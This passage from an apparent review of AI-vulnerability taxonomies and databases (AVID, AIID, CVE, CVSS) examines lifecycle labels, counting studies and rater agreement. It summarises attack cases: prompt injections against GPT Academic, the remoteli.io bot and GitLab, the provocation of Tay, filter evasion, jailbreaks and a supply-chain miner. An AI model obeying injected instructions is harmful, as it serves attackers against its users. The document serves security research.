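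"Effect" is a loose name for this list. Accuracy and group fairness are properties that can get worse, like Pispa and Halunen's attributes, but data poisoning is an attack and insufficient training data is a cause. From a record labelled only "data poisoning", a reader could not tell whether the model had become less accurate, less fair or both.

The lifecycle view is for developers. Its six stages come from CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, a widely used plan for data projects. A bank building a loan model would go through them roughly like this:

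- L01, Business Understanding: the bank decides that it wants to predict who will repay.
- L02, Data Understanding: analysts look through its past loans.
- L03, Data Preparation: they clean the records and choose which facts about applicants to use.
- L04, Model Development: engineers train the model.
- L05, Evaluation: they test it.
- L06, Deployment: the bank starts using it.

Pispa and Halunen's training phase would cover most of L02 to L04. AVID divides this work more finely, so a record could distinguish a mistake in collecting loan data from one in cleaning it. But CRISP-DM is a plan for analysing data, and none of the six stages obviously covers writing the ordinary software around a model, where many of the flaws with CVE identifiers arise.

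### Vulnerabilities, reports and the strength of evidence

AVID has two kinds of record. A vulnerability describes a recurring AI failure, and a report describes one occurrence, with evidence. Several reports can support one vulnerability, much as several news articles can support one incident in AIID. AVID's *Base Classes* sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain. The examples in the table come from AVID's *Database*, which lists all its records.

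| Type | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative judgment from one sample or a handful | ChatGPT linked the wrong authors to papers |
| Advisory | A qualitative judgment from several incidents | ChatGPT failed to follow limits on which words to use |
| Measurement | A number, with the data and the metric behind it | A model's result on a test of social bias |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | Gender bias in the sentences that BERT, a language model, completed |

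The last type would be a useful addition to Pispa and Halunen's scheme, which has no thresholds. If a cataloguer marks a loss of fairness as a Detection, readers know that somebody measured it and compared the result with a standard, though they still have to look up which standard.

AVID's editors apply the types more loosely than the definitions suggest. They have filed reports taken from single CVE records as advisories, although a CVE record normally describes one flaw and does not have to involve an incident.

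The documentation's main example of the two kinds of record also seems to contain a mistake. It describes a vulnerability about gender bias in BERT and names two reports, R0001 and R0002 of 2022, that measure the bias in different contexts. In the database, R0002 is about another model, xlm-roberta-base, and the second BERT report appears to be R0003.

### A biased sentiment model labelled "Deployment"

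AVID-2025-R0002 is a report on a version of DistilBERT, a small language model compressed from BERT. Developers use this version for sentiment analysis, or judging whether a text is positive or negative. It rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country filled in, which should make no difference. A March 2022 tweet mentioned India and Iraq, and the model's documentation now lists the problem as a known bias.

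Krawczyk and colleagues show that the report has the domain "Ethics", the subcategories for bias and group fairness, and the stage "L06: Deployment". The domain and subcategories are easy to accept, but the stage is odd, because a model normally picks up this kind of bias during training. *Annals of AI bias*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, attributes the same model's biases to its training material. The post didn't trace this particular bias to its source, but it is hard to see how deployment could have created it.

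"Deployment" is correct as the stage in which the bias affects people and in which somebody noticed it. It is wrong, or at least doubtful, as the stage in which the flaw arose, and it can't record when an attack happened because there was no attacker. The developers could have caught the problem during evaluation (L05) by running the same sentence through the model with the name of every country. Since the lifecycle view is supposed to be for developers, "Evaluation" or "Data Understanding" would have been a more useful label for a developer who wants to avoid the same mistake.

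Pispa and Halunen would probably put this model's flaw under the training stage, where they place unrepresentative training sets. The two schemes would then put the same flaw in different stages, even though both have a stage called deployment.

### Whether AVID covers only development

AVID's taxonomy covers deployment as well as development, so Pispa and Halunen were mistaken in their main objection, that it covers only development and has no place for later problems such as a degraded sensor. L06 is a deployment stage, and AVID's editors used it in the Tay entry for an attack on a system already in public use. The database also includes failures in operation, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian.

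The effect view also covers the degraded sensor. Under Performance, it lists "data drift", in which the inputs gradually change from those the model was trained on, as happens when a camera lens gets scratched. It also lists "concept drift", in which the right answers change, and "feedback loops". The categories that Pispa and Halunen criticised as too broad, too narrow or misaligned come from this list, so they presumably saw something similar.

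When AVID's developers launched the first version, they described the lifecycle view as the steps of "a typical AI development workflow". That wording may have led some readers to think the view excludes everything after development.

Krawczyk and colleagues repeated the objection in 2026. They write that AVID "does not currently cover deployment or operational aspects", but they also list L06 among its stages and print the sentiment report, with its "Deployment" label, as their example of an entry. Their review covers all six works that Pispa and Halunen reviewed, so they may have taken the point from the earlier paper without checking it against the example.

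A narrower version of the objection is right, because AVID's deployment stage, L06, doesn't distinguish between things that happen at different times during years of operation. A flaw present when a spam filter goes live, one introduced by a later update, and one that develops because spammers change their habits would all get L06. If the owner retrains the filter every month, each retraining repeats stages L02 to L05, and a label of "L03" wouldn't show whether the bad data arrived before the release or two years later.

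Pispa and Halunen preferred ENISA's lifecycle to AVID's partly because it includes maintenance and continuous retraining, which AVID's does not. They also praised it for starting with the business reason for building a system, but AVID's starts there too, with L01. Their own classification is clearer than AVID's because it explicitly includes maintenance in deployment, but it would probably still give all three flaws in the spam filter the same label, as AVID's does.

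### The quality of the early records

Tuovinen and Halunen went through every AVID entry in November 2023 while searching several databases for attacks that had done real harm. They expected AVID to be the most promising source but found it disappointing.

They found that contributors had not kept vulnerabilities and reports apart. Many entries filed as vulnerabilities describe a single event and should have been reports. Some entries appear as both with the same text, such as the one on ChatGPT's failure to follow limits on word choice. In the database, two of the three reports from 2023 have the same title as a vulnerability from that year. A researcher who counted stage labels across all the records would count those failures twice.

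Other entries were unfinished or wrong. One, on fairness problems in a language model, had placeholder text where the details should have been. Another, on New York's system for evaluating schoolteachers, described a different case, apparently because somebody had pasted the wrong text. Nobody had noticed these errors, even though the collection was small enough to read in an afternoon. They are extreme examples, and Tuovinen and Halunen don't give an error rate.

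AVID then had fewer than 50 entries of both kinds, compared with about 650 incidents in AIID. A careful editor could have checked every entry in a database that small, including its stage label. The small size also makes AVID weak evidence about how AI systems fail. If 20 of 50 entries had been labelled "Deployment", that could reflect which cases a few volunteers found interesting.

### The rebuild of 2026

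In early 2026, AVID's developers rebuilt the database. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar explains that it will now cover only general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, the models behind them, tools for developers, and agents. He argues that many of the failures that matter now happen in whole systems, and cites a prompt injection in the program GPT Academic that let an attacker run commands.

AVID keeps its old entries, marked as legacy records, but its new scope excludes most of the systems that people have used to explain AI vulnerabilities. It has no obvious place for a new report on a road-sign classifier or a chip that runs an image-recognition network, the two cases that Pispa and Halunen classified. The new scope would also exclude a bank's loan model, unless the bank had built it on a language model.

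The release added 277 reports. Some came from CVE records, including those for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and others came from companies and automated tests of language models. It added no new vulnerability entries, and Majumdar says there will be none for now because people who work on AI security haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This is a sensible way to avoid the confusion that Tuovinen and Halunen found, but it also means that nobody is grouping the new reports by their underlying flaw, so several reports could describe the same one.

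By late March 2026, AVID's report numbering for the year had reached 709. More than half of those reports were results from garak, a program that tests language models by sending them sets of prompts called probes. Each report covers one model and one probe. Tests of one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, account for 88 reports in the AVID list. Their titles show that the model was tested, but not whether it failed. So although AVID grew to more than ten times its 2023 size in a few months, the number of known flaws in it may have grown much more slowly.

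### Stage labels in the new reports

Four of the reports that AVID took from CVE records show how its editors now use the stage label. Three concern DB-GPT, a tool for querying databases with a language model, and one concerns AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with documents. All four have the stage label "L06: Deployment".

AVID (2026) reports that DB-GPT version 0.6.0 did not properly check the name of a file that a user asked to delete, so an attacker could delete any file on the server. AVID also reports two other DB-GPT flaws that let an attacker write files anywhere, in one case through the feature that adds documents for the model to search. The AnythingLLM flaw is, according to AVID, the same general type as the first.

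Each attack happens during deployment but exploits a coding mistake made before the release. To prevent such flaws, an engineer would review the code that handles file names. None of the six stages points to that code, which may be why the label is L06. Or a program may have chosen the label, since AVID's software tools can automatically turn a CVE record into a report.

The sentiment model, Tay and these four flaws have very different origins, but all six records are labelled "Deployment". Six records are too few to show that AVID's editors always choose that label, and the four recent ones are all conventional software flaws, so they reveal little about the labels on the garak results. But if most of the collection has the same label, it does little to distinguish one record from another and mainly indicates that people were using the system when it failed.

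The effect labels on the four reports are no more helpful. Each report has the subcategory "Software Vulnerability", which doesn't describe any damage. The conventional CVSS scores in the same reports are more informative than these labels designed for AI. For the file-deletion flaw, the scores show high damage to availability, low damage to integrity and none to confidentiality.

AVID does show that reports can at least be given a stage label. CVE records have no field for one, but a person or program added a label to each of these reports, so filling in the field is evidently not the main difficulty.

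### The Taxonomy Library

Until the rebuild, AVID's editors mapped every record to AVID's own taxonomy. That taxonomy is now one of several in the Taxonomy Library, and users can also sort the records by CVSS score, ATLAS technique or a private scheme. Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy captures everything that could go wrong with AI. He says that security teams think in CVSS scores, policy teams in regulatory categories and engineers in lifecycle stages, and that all of them should be able to work from the same evidence.

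The library uses a tag format from MISP, a platform for sharing information about security threats. Each tag has three parts: the name of the taxonomy, a category, and a value. According to AVID, anyone can propose a new taxonomy by writing a short file that lists its categories and values. Pispa and Halunen's classification would fit easily, with phase, attribute and level as the categories. The sentiment model might then be tagged "pispa-halunen:phase:training" next to AVID's own tag for deployment, and a reader would see at once that the two schemes use different stages.

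This conflicts with Pispa and Halunen's wish for a single taxonomy that would let everyone "talk about the same thing in one place". Majumdar's approach is more realistic, because security teams, auditors and engineers already use different schemes and are unlikely to give them up. But somebody has to apply each additional taxonomy to hundreds of reports, and tags that only some reports have are of limited use for searching, as the optional classifications in AIID already show. New tags would also need facts to support them. Whoever tagged the sentiment report "training" would still need evidence of where the bias came from, which the report does not contain.

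## What researchers found when they sorted existing records

Several research teams have tried to learn about attacks on AI from existing records. The databases rarely had the labels the teams needed, so they read descriptions and news articles and added the labels themselves, or had a language model do it.

### Attacks that did real harm

In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six collections to find out how much harm attackers had done by exploiting AI vulnerabilities. Four cover AI: AIID, AVID, a map called Where in the World is AI?, and AIAAIC. AIAAIC had about 1,400 entries, but it also includes incidents involving other kinds of algorithm and automation. The other two are general cybersecurity databases, CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC).

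The researchers searched AIID and AIAAIC for words that suggest malice, such as "breach" and "hack". In the two cybersecurity databases, where nearly every entry involves malice, they searched for words that suggest AI, such as "model", "poison" and "prompt". They read all the AVID entries and all the cases on the map that weren't marked as helpful. Then they checked each candidate by hand against four criteria: a real incident, an intruder, demonstrable harm, and a flaw in an AI component.

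Six incidents met all four criteria. The last column of the table shows how Pispa and Halunen would probably label the phase in which the attackers acted.

| Incident | What the attackers did | Harm | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Provoked it into inflammatory replies | Twitter users saw hate speech | Deployment |
| Facebook's fact checks during the COVID pandemic | Made small changes to posts so that the filter missed them | Users saw disinformation | Deployment |
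| The Twitter bot remoteli.io | Used prompt injection to give it instructions | The bot behaved in ways its owner didn't intend | Deployment |
| TikTok's content moderation | Uploaded many versions of a video of a suicide | Users saw traumatising content | Deployment |
| A Chinese local government's tax system | Hijacked a camera to get past facial recognition | $77 million in fraudulent invoices | Deployment |
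| PyTorch, a machine-learning library | Replaced a component it depends on with malicious code | An unknown number of people downloaded the code | Development |

Even this short list depends on judgment. Tuovinen and Halunen include PyTorch because it is widely used in machine learning, but replacing a software component is a conventional attack, and their own criteria exclude conventional flaws in AI systems. A stricter reader would leave it out and count five incidents, or four if they also thought the weakness in the tax case was in the camera connection rather than the facial recognition.

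Another 27 incidents met three criteria fully and the fourth partially. Most were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more might have been relevant, but their database entries had too little detail to tell, sometimes because the only source was a paywalled news article. The wider group includes cases of identical twins getting past face and voice recognition, and of customer service robots that an attacker could use to spy on people.

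The two cybersecurity databases contributed none of these 41 incidents. Tuovinen and Halunen give four possible explanations for finding so few overall:

- Attackers rarely exploit AI vulnerabilities.
- Attackers do exploit them, but nobody reports it, perhaps because the victim wants to protect its reputation.
- People report the attacks, but the reports are somewhere other than these six databases.
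- The reports are in the databases, but the search missed them.

They assume that all four contributed, but have no evidence of how much each did. A further explanation applies to the cybersecurity databases. The search counted only entries that described a flaw in an AI component, but many such flaws don't qualify for a CVE identifier, and CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that have one. The search and the catalogue therefore each excluded much of what the other would have accepted.

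The results may also overrepresent some technologies. Journalists and academics pay a lot of attention to self-driving cars, so reports about them are common whether or not the cars are unusually easy to attack. The search is almost three years old and predates most CVE records for attacks such as prompt injection.

### Counting AI flaws among CVE records

A CVE record has no field that marks a product as AI, so anyone counting AI vulnerabilities has to decide which records to include. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language-model agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: unrelated to AI, "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI". One agent proposed a classification and another criticised it.

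About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two thirds of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as ordinary coding mistakes in the software used to build or run models. The other third (0.52% of all records, or about 670) involved attacks on AI itself.

The agents then matched those 670 records to the attack types in the NIST terminology by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST assigns attacks to training or deployment, so the match also gives a rough lifecycle stage, but only the stage at which the attacker acts. Maugeri also found that CVE records cover some of NIST's attack types poorly.

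Because so few of the records are relevant, even a small error rate can greatly change the total. If the agents had wrongly labelled one in 1,000 of the 126,000 records unrelated to AI as adversarial, they would have produced 126 false cases, almost a fifth of the reported total. An error rate of one in 200 would have produced 630 false cases, which could account for nearly the whole total. The agents could also have missed real cases, particularly when a description doesn't mention that the product uses a model.

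Maugeri recommends that CVE descriptions be more detailed and that future studies also use the full advisories and the linked CWE and CAPEC entries. The advisories would help when they are public, but the links in GitLab's record for CVE-2024-3303 are restricted.

Two security companies got very different results because they defined AI vulnerabilities differently. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts vulnerabilities in eight subcategories of AI. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counts only those in AI frameworks and their implementations, excluding secondary tools such as website plugins with AI features.

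| Count | Period | AI-related CVEs | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 | 1.57% |
| Trend Micro | 2025 | 2,130 | 4.42% |
| Fluency Security | Part of 2025 | 13 | Not given |

Trend Micro found more AI vulnerabilities in one year than Maugeri found in almost five, and over 160 times as many as Fluency Security found in part of that year. No single count is correct, because the total depends on how AI is defined, such as whether it includes a plugin that sends text to a chatbot. Trend Micro reports that AI vulnerabilities grew by 34.6% in 2025, compared with 17.9% for all CVEs, but a narrower definition could give a different rate.

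### Assigning attacks to stages

Tidjon and Khomh asked in 2022 which phases of machine learning attackers target most. They collected 89 attack scenarios: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from AIID and 14 from academic papers. ATLAS already listed the tactics and techniques for its cases, but the researchers had to work them out for the other 74 by reading.

For AIID, the researchers used a program to collect entries from 2018 to 2022 containing the word "attack", then read the linked news articles. Only 13 of the 60 entries matched any technique in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and because some described the same event, they covered only eight attacks. The techniques therefore came from 37 attacks in total, far fewer than the headline figure of 89.

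Some of the eight have little to do with attacks on AI. One entry covers Tek Fog, an app that people in India allegedly used to spread propaganda and hijack inactive WhatsApp accounts. Tidjon and Khomh labelled it with a technique for preparing a stand-in machine-learning model, speculating that the app "may" have used a language model such as GPT-2 to write its messages. Any such model would have belonged to the attackers. Another entry describes criminals who cloned a company director's voice. In a third, the theft of $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by programs on a blockchain, did not depend on machine learning.

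Only three of the eight are clearly attacks on AI systems. One involves poachers who evaded a wildlife park's security system, and the other two seem to describe the same research on Tesla's Autopilot. If attackers used the AI as a tool, it makes little sense to classify the attack by the AI's lifecycle stage. AIID includes such cases because it records harm involving AI, whoever was using it.

The most targeted phases were testing, inference (when a finished model processes inputs), training and data collection. These cover most of a model's life, so the finding doesn't narrow down where to put defences. It also partly reflects the choice of papers. The researchers labelled eight of the 14 papers as describing ways to evade a model. Attackers do this by altering the model's inputs, so those papers would have made inference look like a common target.

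Tidjon and Khomh also searched the discussions of 845 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub. Filtering by words such as "vuln" and "attack" left 34 projects, and only 11 had usable information. Some discussions described a security problem without giving its CVE identifier, so the researchers had to follow links to mailing lists and other sites to find the identifier. When they tried to automate this fully, they got too many false matches.

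In a follow-up study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from AIID and 55 from academic literature. They relied more on a language model for the reading than the earlier study did, using ChatGPT-4o to extract techniques, vulnerabilities and lifecycle stages from more than 300 articles. The model had to base its answers on passages it retrieved from those articles.

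This is a much faster way to get stage labels, but they may not be repeatable. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.4. At any setting above zero, the model can give a different answer for the same article on another run. Foundjem and colleagues say they validated their severity scores against real CVEs and the costs of incidents, but accurate severity scores don't show that the stage labels are right.

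The paper's abstract and introduction also differ. The abstract says the dominant techniques disproportionately affect pretraining and inference, while the introduction gives the same four phases as the 2022 study. The introduction also wrongly lists GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network. Because 55 of the 93 threats come from academic work, the stages reflect what researchers study more than what criminals do.

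### Building new categories from incidents

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare the risks of different AI failures, such as a chatbot that invents facts and a recommendation system whose inputs have drifted. They thought AIID and AVID described incidents in detail but had no structured way to score them, and that organisations had no standard taxonomy to reuse. So they built their own taxonomy from more than 1,200 incidents, with seven domains, 29 groups of vulnerabilities and over 120 types of failure.

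For each vulnerability, CORTEX multiplies a measure of likelihood by a measure of impact, then adjusts the result for the setting, the applicable rules, technical exposure, and the risk that remains after safeguards. It then simulates many possible outcomes to show how uncertain the score is. The score depends on facts about each setting, but the core fields of an AIID entry contain few of them.

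The 29 groups range from input integrity and model behaviour to legal compliance and harm after deployment. They therefore mix causes, effects and breaches of rules, much as AVID's effect view does. A loan model that rejects more women because of poisoned data could fit several groups.

Likelihood is also hard to estimate from AIID. If 100 of the 1,200 incidents involved facial recognition, that could mean it fails often, that many organisations use it, or that newspapers often write about it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many systems were in use and how many failures nobody reported.

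Different sources can emphasize different kinds of problems. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), compared the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles. Content safety issues, such as a chatbot producing harmful text, dominated the incidents. The policies and articles focused more on technical problems earlier in the chain, which they treated in isolation. A classification based on incidents would therefore need more detail about harmful content and less about technical attacks than one based on academic papers.

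### Whether two people would choose the same labels

In all these studies, people or programs read a description and choose a label. If two careful people choose differently, the totals depend partly on who did the labelling. CVSS is a good test case for this because security professionals use it constantly and its definitions are published.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate four of eight flaws each, using version 3.1. They focused on three questions that experienced users had described as difficult: where the attacker must be, whether another user must take part, and whether the attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's security authority (its "scope").

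They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient:

Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance expected from random answers)

A value of 1 means everyone agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more than if they had answered at random. For a question with two possible answers, coded 0 and 1, random answers have a variance of 0.25. If people split 60% to 40%, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the coefficient is only 0.04.

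| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Malicious web content opened in Google Chrome | On the network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Where the attacker must be | Malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | On the local system, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Where the attacker must be | Interception of network traffic | Anywhere on the network, about 60% | 0.75 |
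| Whether another user must take part | Malicious link that a victim must click | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| Whether another user must take part | Malicious code stored on a web page | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
| Whether the scope changes | Five different flaws | No, about 60% for each | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The coefficient of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. It places the possible answers on a scale and gives less weight to disagreements between neighbouring answers, which were most of the disagreements about the intercepted traffic.

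The disagreement over the Acrobat case resembles the one over the altered stop sign's lifecycle stage. A victim might receive the document by email, so 40% of participants said the attack came over the network. Others pointed out that the flaw is in a program on the victim's own computer. CVSS has official guidance on such cases, spread over several documents, but people still disagreed.

The results for scope are worse. According to the official examples, scope changes in two of the five flaws, but the participants split about 60 to 40 in the same direction on all five. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people, you get "10 coin tosses". Pispa and Halunen's level of effect also requires a judgment about whether an attack goes beyond a system's bounds, and they offer far less guidance than CVSS does.

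Participants' own ratings also changed over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity, such as high instead of medium. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Participants who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency has more to do with CVSS itself than with the people using it. They also cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of the ratings participants made with an older version of CVSS differed in severity from the NVD's.

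The survey also included two weaknesses that cause no direct damage but can make another attack easier. One was a server that reveals which software version it runs. Under the official rules, a flaw that causes no damage should have a severity of "none", but fewer than 10% of participants gave that answer for either weakness. One participant deliberately chose a wrong answer elsewhere in the form to force a low score. Pispa and Halunen intend step 1 of their scale mainly for this kind of "informational" vulnerability, so cataloguers might be just as reluctant to use that step.

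These results don't transfer directly to the three-part classification. The researchers picked questions they expected people to find difficult, and people might agree more easily about whether a flaw arose during training. But the researchers mostly avoided the questions about damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, because the answers depend too much on how an organisation uses the software. Participants' comments included 67 complaints about missing context for those questions, compared with three to nine for each question in the table. The affected attributes and the level of effect also describe damage, so people would probably make the same complaint about them.

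Tests of agreement on the new labels should also account for people choosing a label out of habit. If two people each labeled 90% of AVID's reports "Deployment" without reading them, and gave the rest one other label, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure for categories with no natural order, corrects for this chance agreement. If the two people agreed on 88% of the reports, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is much less reassuring than 88%.

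### One flaw in several classes

People can classify the same thing differently without any of them making a mistake. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, argued that a taxonomy should give each thing a unique place. Two zoologists classifying the same species, for example, should arrive at the same sequence of groups, from kingdom to genus. Giving each security flaw a unique place would let people count the known flaws of each kind and decide where to concentrate their efforts.

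Bishop and Bailey tested three classification schemes, PA, RISOS and Aslam's, on two security flaws. Under every scheme, both flaws could go in more than one class, depending on the viewpoint of the person classifying them.

A common type of flaw shows how this happens. A program with wide privileges keeps a log for an ordinary user. It checks that the user may write to the log file, then opens it. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the program writes to that instead. The program's author would say that the mistake was to check and open the file in separate steps. Someone working on the operating system might say that a file name should refer to the same file in both steps. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different classifications.

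Prompt injection is also hard to assign to a single phase. A model developer might choose training, because the model never learned to separate instructions from other text. An application developer might choose development, because the application put untrusted text into the prompt. Pispa and Halunen would probably choose deployment, because that is when the attacker acts. If contributors to a database used all three labels for similar flaws, an engineer who searched under one phase would miss the flaws filed under the other two.

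Ten years later, Bishop and three colleagues suggested another approach, which classifies a flaw by the conditions that must hold for it to exist (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006). *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* arranges these conditions in a tree at different levels of abstraction. A flaw can belong to several classes without ambiguity, because each class corresponds to a condition that is either present or absent.

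A prompt injection like the one in CVE-2024-3303 might depend on three conditions: a stranger can put text in the model's input, the model follows instructions in that text, and the AI feature can read something the stranger can't. Removing any one of them would stop the attack. The model developer and the application developer could both record these conditions even if they disagreed about who was at fault. If they disagreed about a condition, they would know what to check. For example, GitLab could look at the feature's permissions to see whether it could read a private issue.

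## Why the labels are missing, and proposals for adding them

Public databases may lack Pispa and Halunen's labels because the people who report flaws don't have the facts needed to assign them. For example, a researcher who found GitLab's flaw from outside might not have known what the AI feature had permission to read. Other possible reasons are that the databases exist for other purposes or that the labels are too ambiguous for a database to adopt.

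More than one of these explanations can be true, but they have different consequences. If reporters lack the facts, a new field will mostly stay empty. If the databases have other purposes, the labels could be kept elsewhere and linked to the records. If the labels are ambiguous, they should be redefined before any database adds a field.

### Missing information

One argument is that stage and attribute labels are missing because the people who report flaws often lack the information needed for either. To label the stage at which a flaw arose, they must know how the maker trained the model and where its components came from. To label the affected attributes, they need measurements and must know how people use the system.

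The premise that outsiders cannot identify a vulnerability's lifecycle stage is strongest for closed products. Cattell and colleagues note that makers offer most consumer models only through closed interfaces, so outsiders see only inputs and outputs. This limits what they know about the stage at which a vulnerability was introduced, but they can still tell at which stage it is exploited. For example, someone who has just made a prompt injection work knows that the attack happens during deployment.

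Outsiders can also trace a flaw to its origin if enough of the product is public. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes an attack on Ultralytics, which publishes image-recognition software. The attacker exploited a flaw to publish versions of the software that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Developers noticed a discrepancy in the package on Python's public download site, and they diagnosed the attack and shared ways of dealing with it in a GitHub discussion.

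Such discussions contain a lot of information that never reaches a database. Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million discussions and issue reports from GitHub and Hugging Face, and trained a classifier to find the ones about security. It found 312,868, or 14%, although only about 1% contained words such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". The number of these posts has grown much faster than the number of CVE records. The total is a rough estimate, because they tested the classifier on just 100 posts and their definition of a security issue includes accidents. They sorted a sample of 753 posts by the part of the system involved, such as the model or the data, so the posts still have no stage labels.

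The premise about attributes is harder to dispute. Cattell and colleagues use the example of Facebook's moderation system, in which models and human reviewers apply a complicated rulebook to billions of people. A system that made a million decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy would still make 1,000 mistakes daily. An outsider could therefore collect hundreds of wrongly deleted posts without knowing whether the system had a flaw. Facebook could also reject a valid complaint by citing statistics that the outsider can't check.

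The main weakness of the argument is that makers write some of the records themselves. GitLab wrote its own, and a maker usually knows, or could find out, how it trained or obtained its model. When Bieringer and colleagues asked specialists about their proposed incident reports, some objected that the form asked for information that the reporter wouldn't know or that a company wouldn't want to share. Better access would help reporters find the information, but it wouldn't make companies willing to publish it.

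### What AI vendors accept from outsiders

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examines how outsiders can report flaws to AI companies. The researchers identified 264 vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories, compiled by the market research company Gartner. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in files that websites publish for security researchers, on platforms that handle rewards for reported flaws, and through search engines, then checked the vendors' own websites.

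Of the vendors studied, 64% had some channel for reports: 40% paid rewards, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying, and 8% offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities, though the share was 48% among companies that provide models.

The researchers then analysed what those 48 policies said about AI. The table shows how many times the policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of report.

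| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept reports that named a broken security property, such as one customer being able to access another's data, and less willing to accept complaints about what a model wrote. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and five cited problems that nobody could reproduce reliably.

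5% of vendors accepted reports about content safety, which includes discrimination, toxicity and misinformation. So someone who finds that a hiring model ranks women unfairly may have nowhere to report it. Even if CVE records had a fairness field, few such reports would reach the people who could fill it in.

The supply chain also makes the lifecycle stage harder to establish. Many applications use another company's model, and a researcher may not know which model it is or which company to contact. An application's maker may receive the report but know nothing about how the model was trained. The study recommends that application makers either forward such reports or name their model suppliers.

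However, the 18% figure probably understates how many vendors would act on a report. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Eight other vendors had a separate channel for reporting AI problems, without rewards. The data also end in August 2025, when vendors had been quickly adding AI to their policies for two years.

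The study supports the argument from missing information only indirectly, because it measured whether companies invited reports, not which facts the reporters lacked or what the companies published afterwards. A good reporting channel evidently doesn't guarantee a detailed public record. GitLab's policy covered AI, but its record for CVE-2024-3303 names neither the model nor the feature involved.

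### Databases with different purposes

CVE names flaws, ATLAS describes what attackers do, and AIID records harms. Pispa and Halunen's labels describe vulnerabilities, so it may be a mistake to expect them in a database that records something else. ETSI, a European standards body, found similar differences while preparing a standard for reporting AI incidents. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) identifies three groups of users: independent collectors of incidents, governments with their own repositories, and companies dealing with flaws in their products. It also describes a basic difference between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security.

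It matters whether a database records vulnerabilities or incidents, because one vulnerability can cause incidents with different kinds of damage. For example, a flaw might let intruders alter a loan model that two banks use. They could bias it against one group of applicants at the first bank and make it crash at the second.

The vulnerability could damage both fairness and robustness, but each incident damaged only one of them. If an editor copied the vulnerability's labels to both incidents, each incident's record would include damage that incident did not cause. If the editor based the vulnerability's labels on the first incident alone, the vulnerability's record would omit the risk of a crash.

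This shows that a label means different things in different databases, but it doesn't rule out using the label in more than one kind. A vulnerability record could list the attributes an attacker could damage, an incident record could list those that were damaged, and a link could connect the two records.

The argument explains why ATLAS and AIID lack the labels, but not why CVE does, since CVE records vulnerabilities. CVE's defenders could reply that an administrator who can upgrade doesn't need to know when the flaw arose. But the owner of a poisoned model with no corrected version might.

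### An ambiguous classification

The third explanation is that the labels themselves are ambiguous. A label is useful only if its reader and writer understand it the same way. "Deployment" can refer to when an attack happens or when a flaw arose, the meaning of "level 3" depends on whether the levels start at zero or one, and there is no threshold for deciding when fairness has suffered. If a database adopted these labels, readers couldn't compare its entries, so its editors would be right to leave the labels out.

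This is a better argument against adding the labels now than an explanation of why they are missing. CVE dates from 1999 and the proposed classification from 2024, so CVE's designers couldn't have considered and rejected it. Databases also accept some inconsistency. They publish CVSS scores even though trained users often disagree about them, presumably because a rough score still helps people decide what to fix first.

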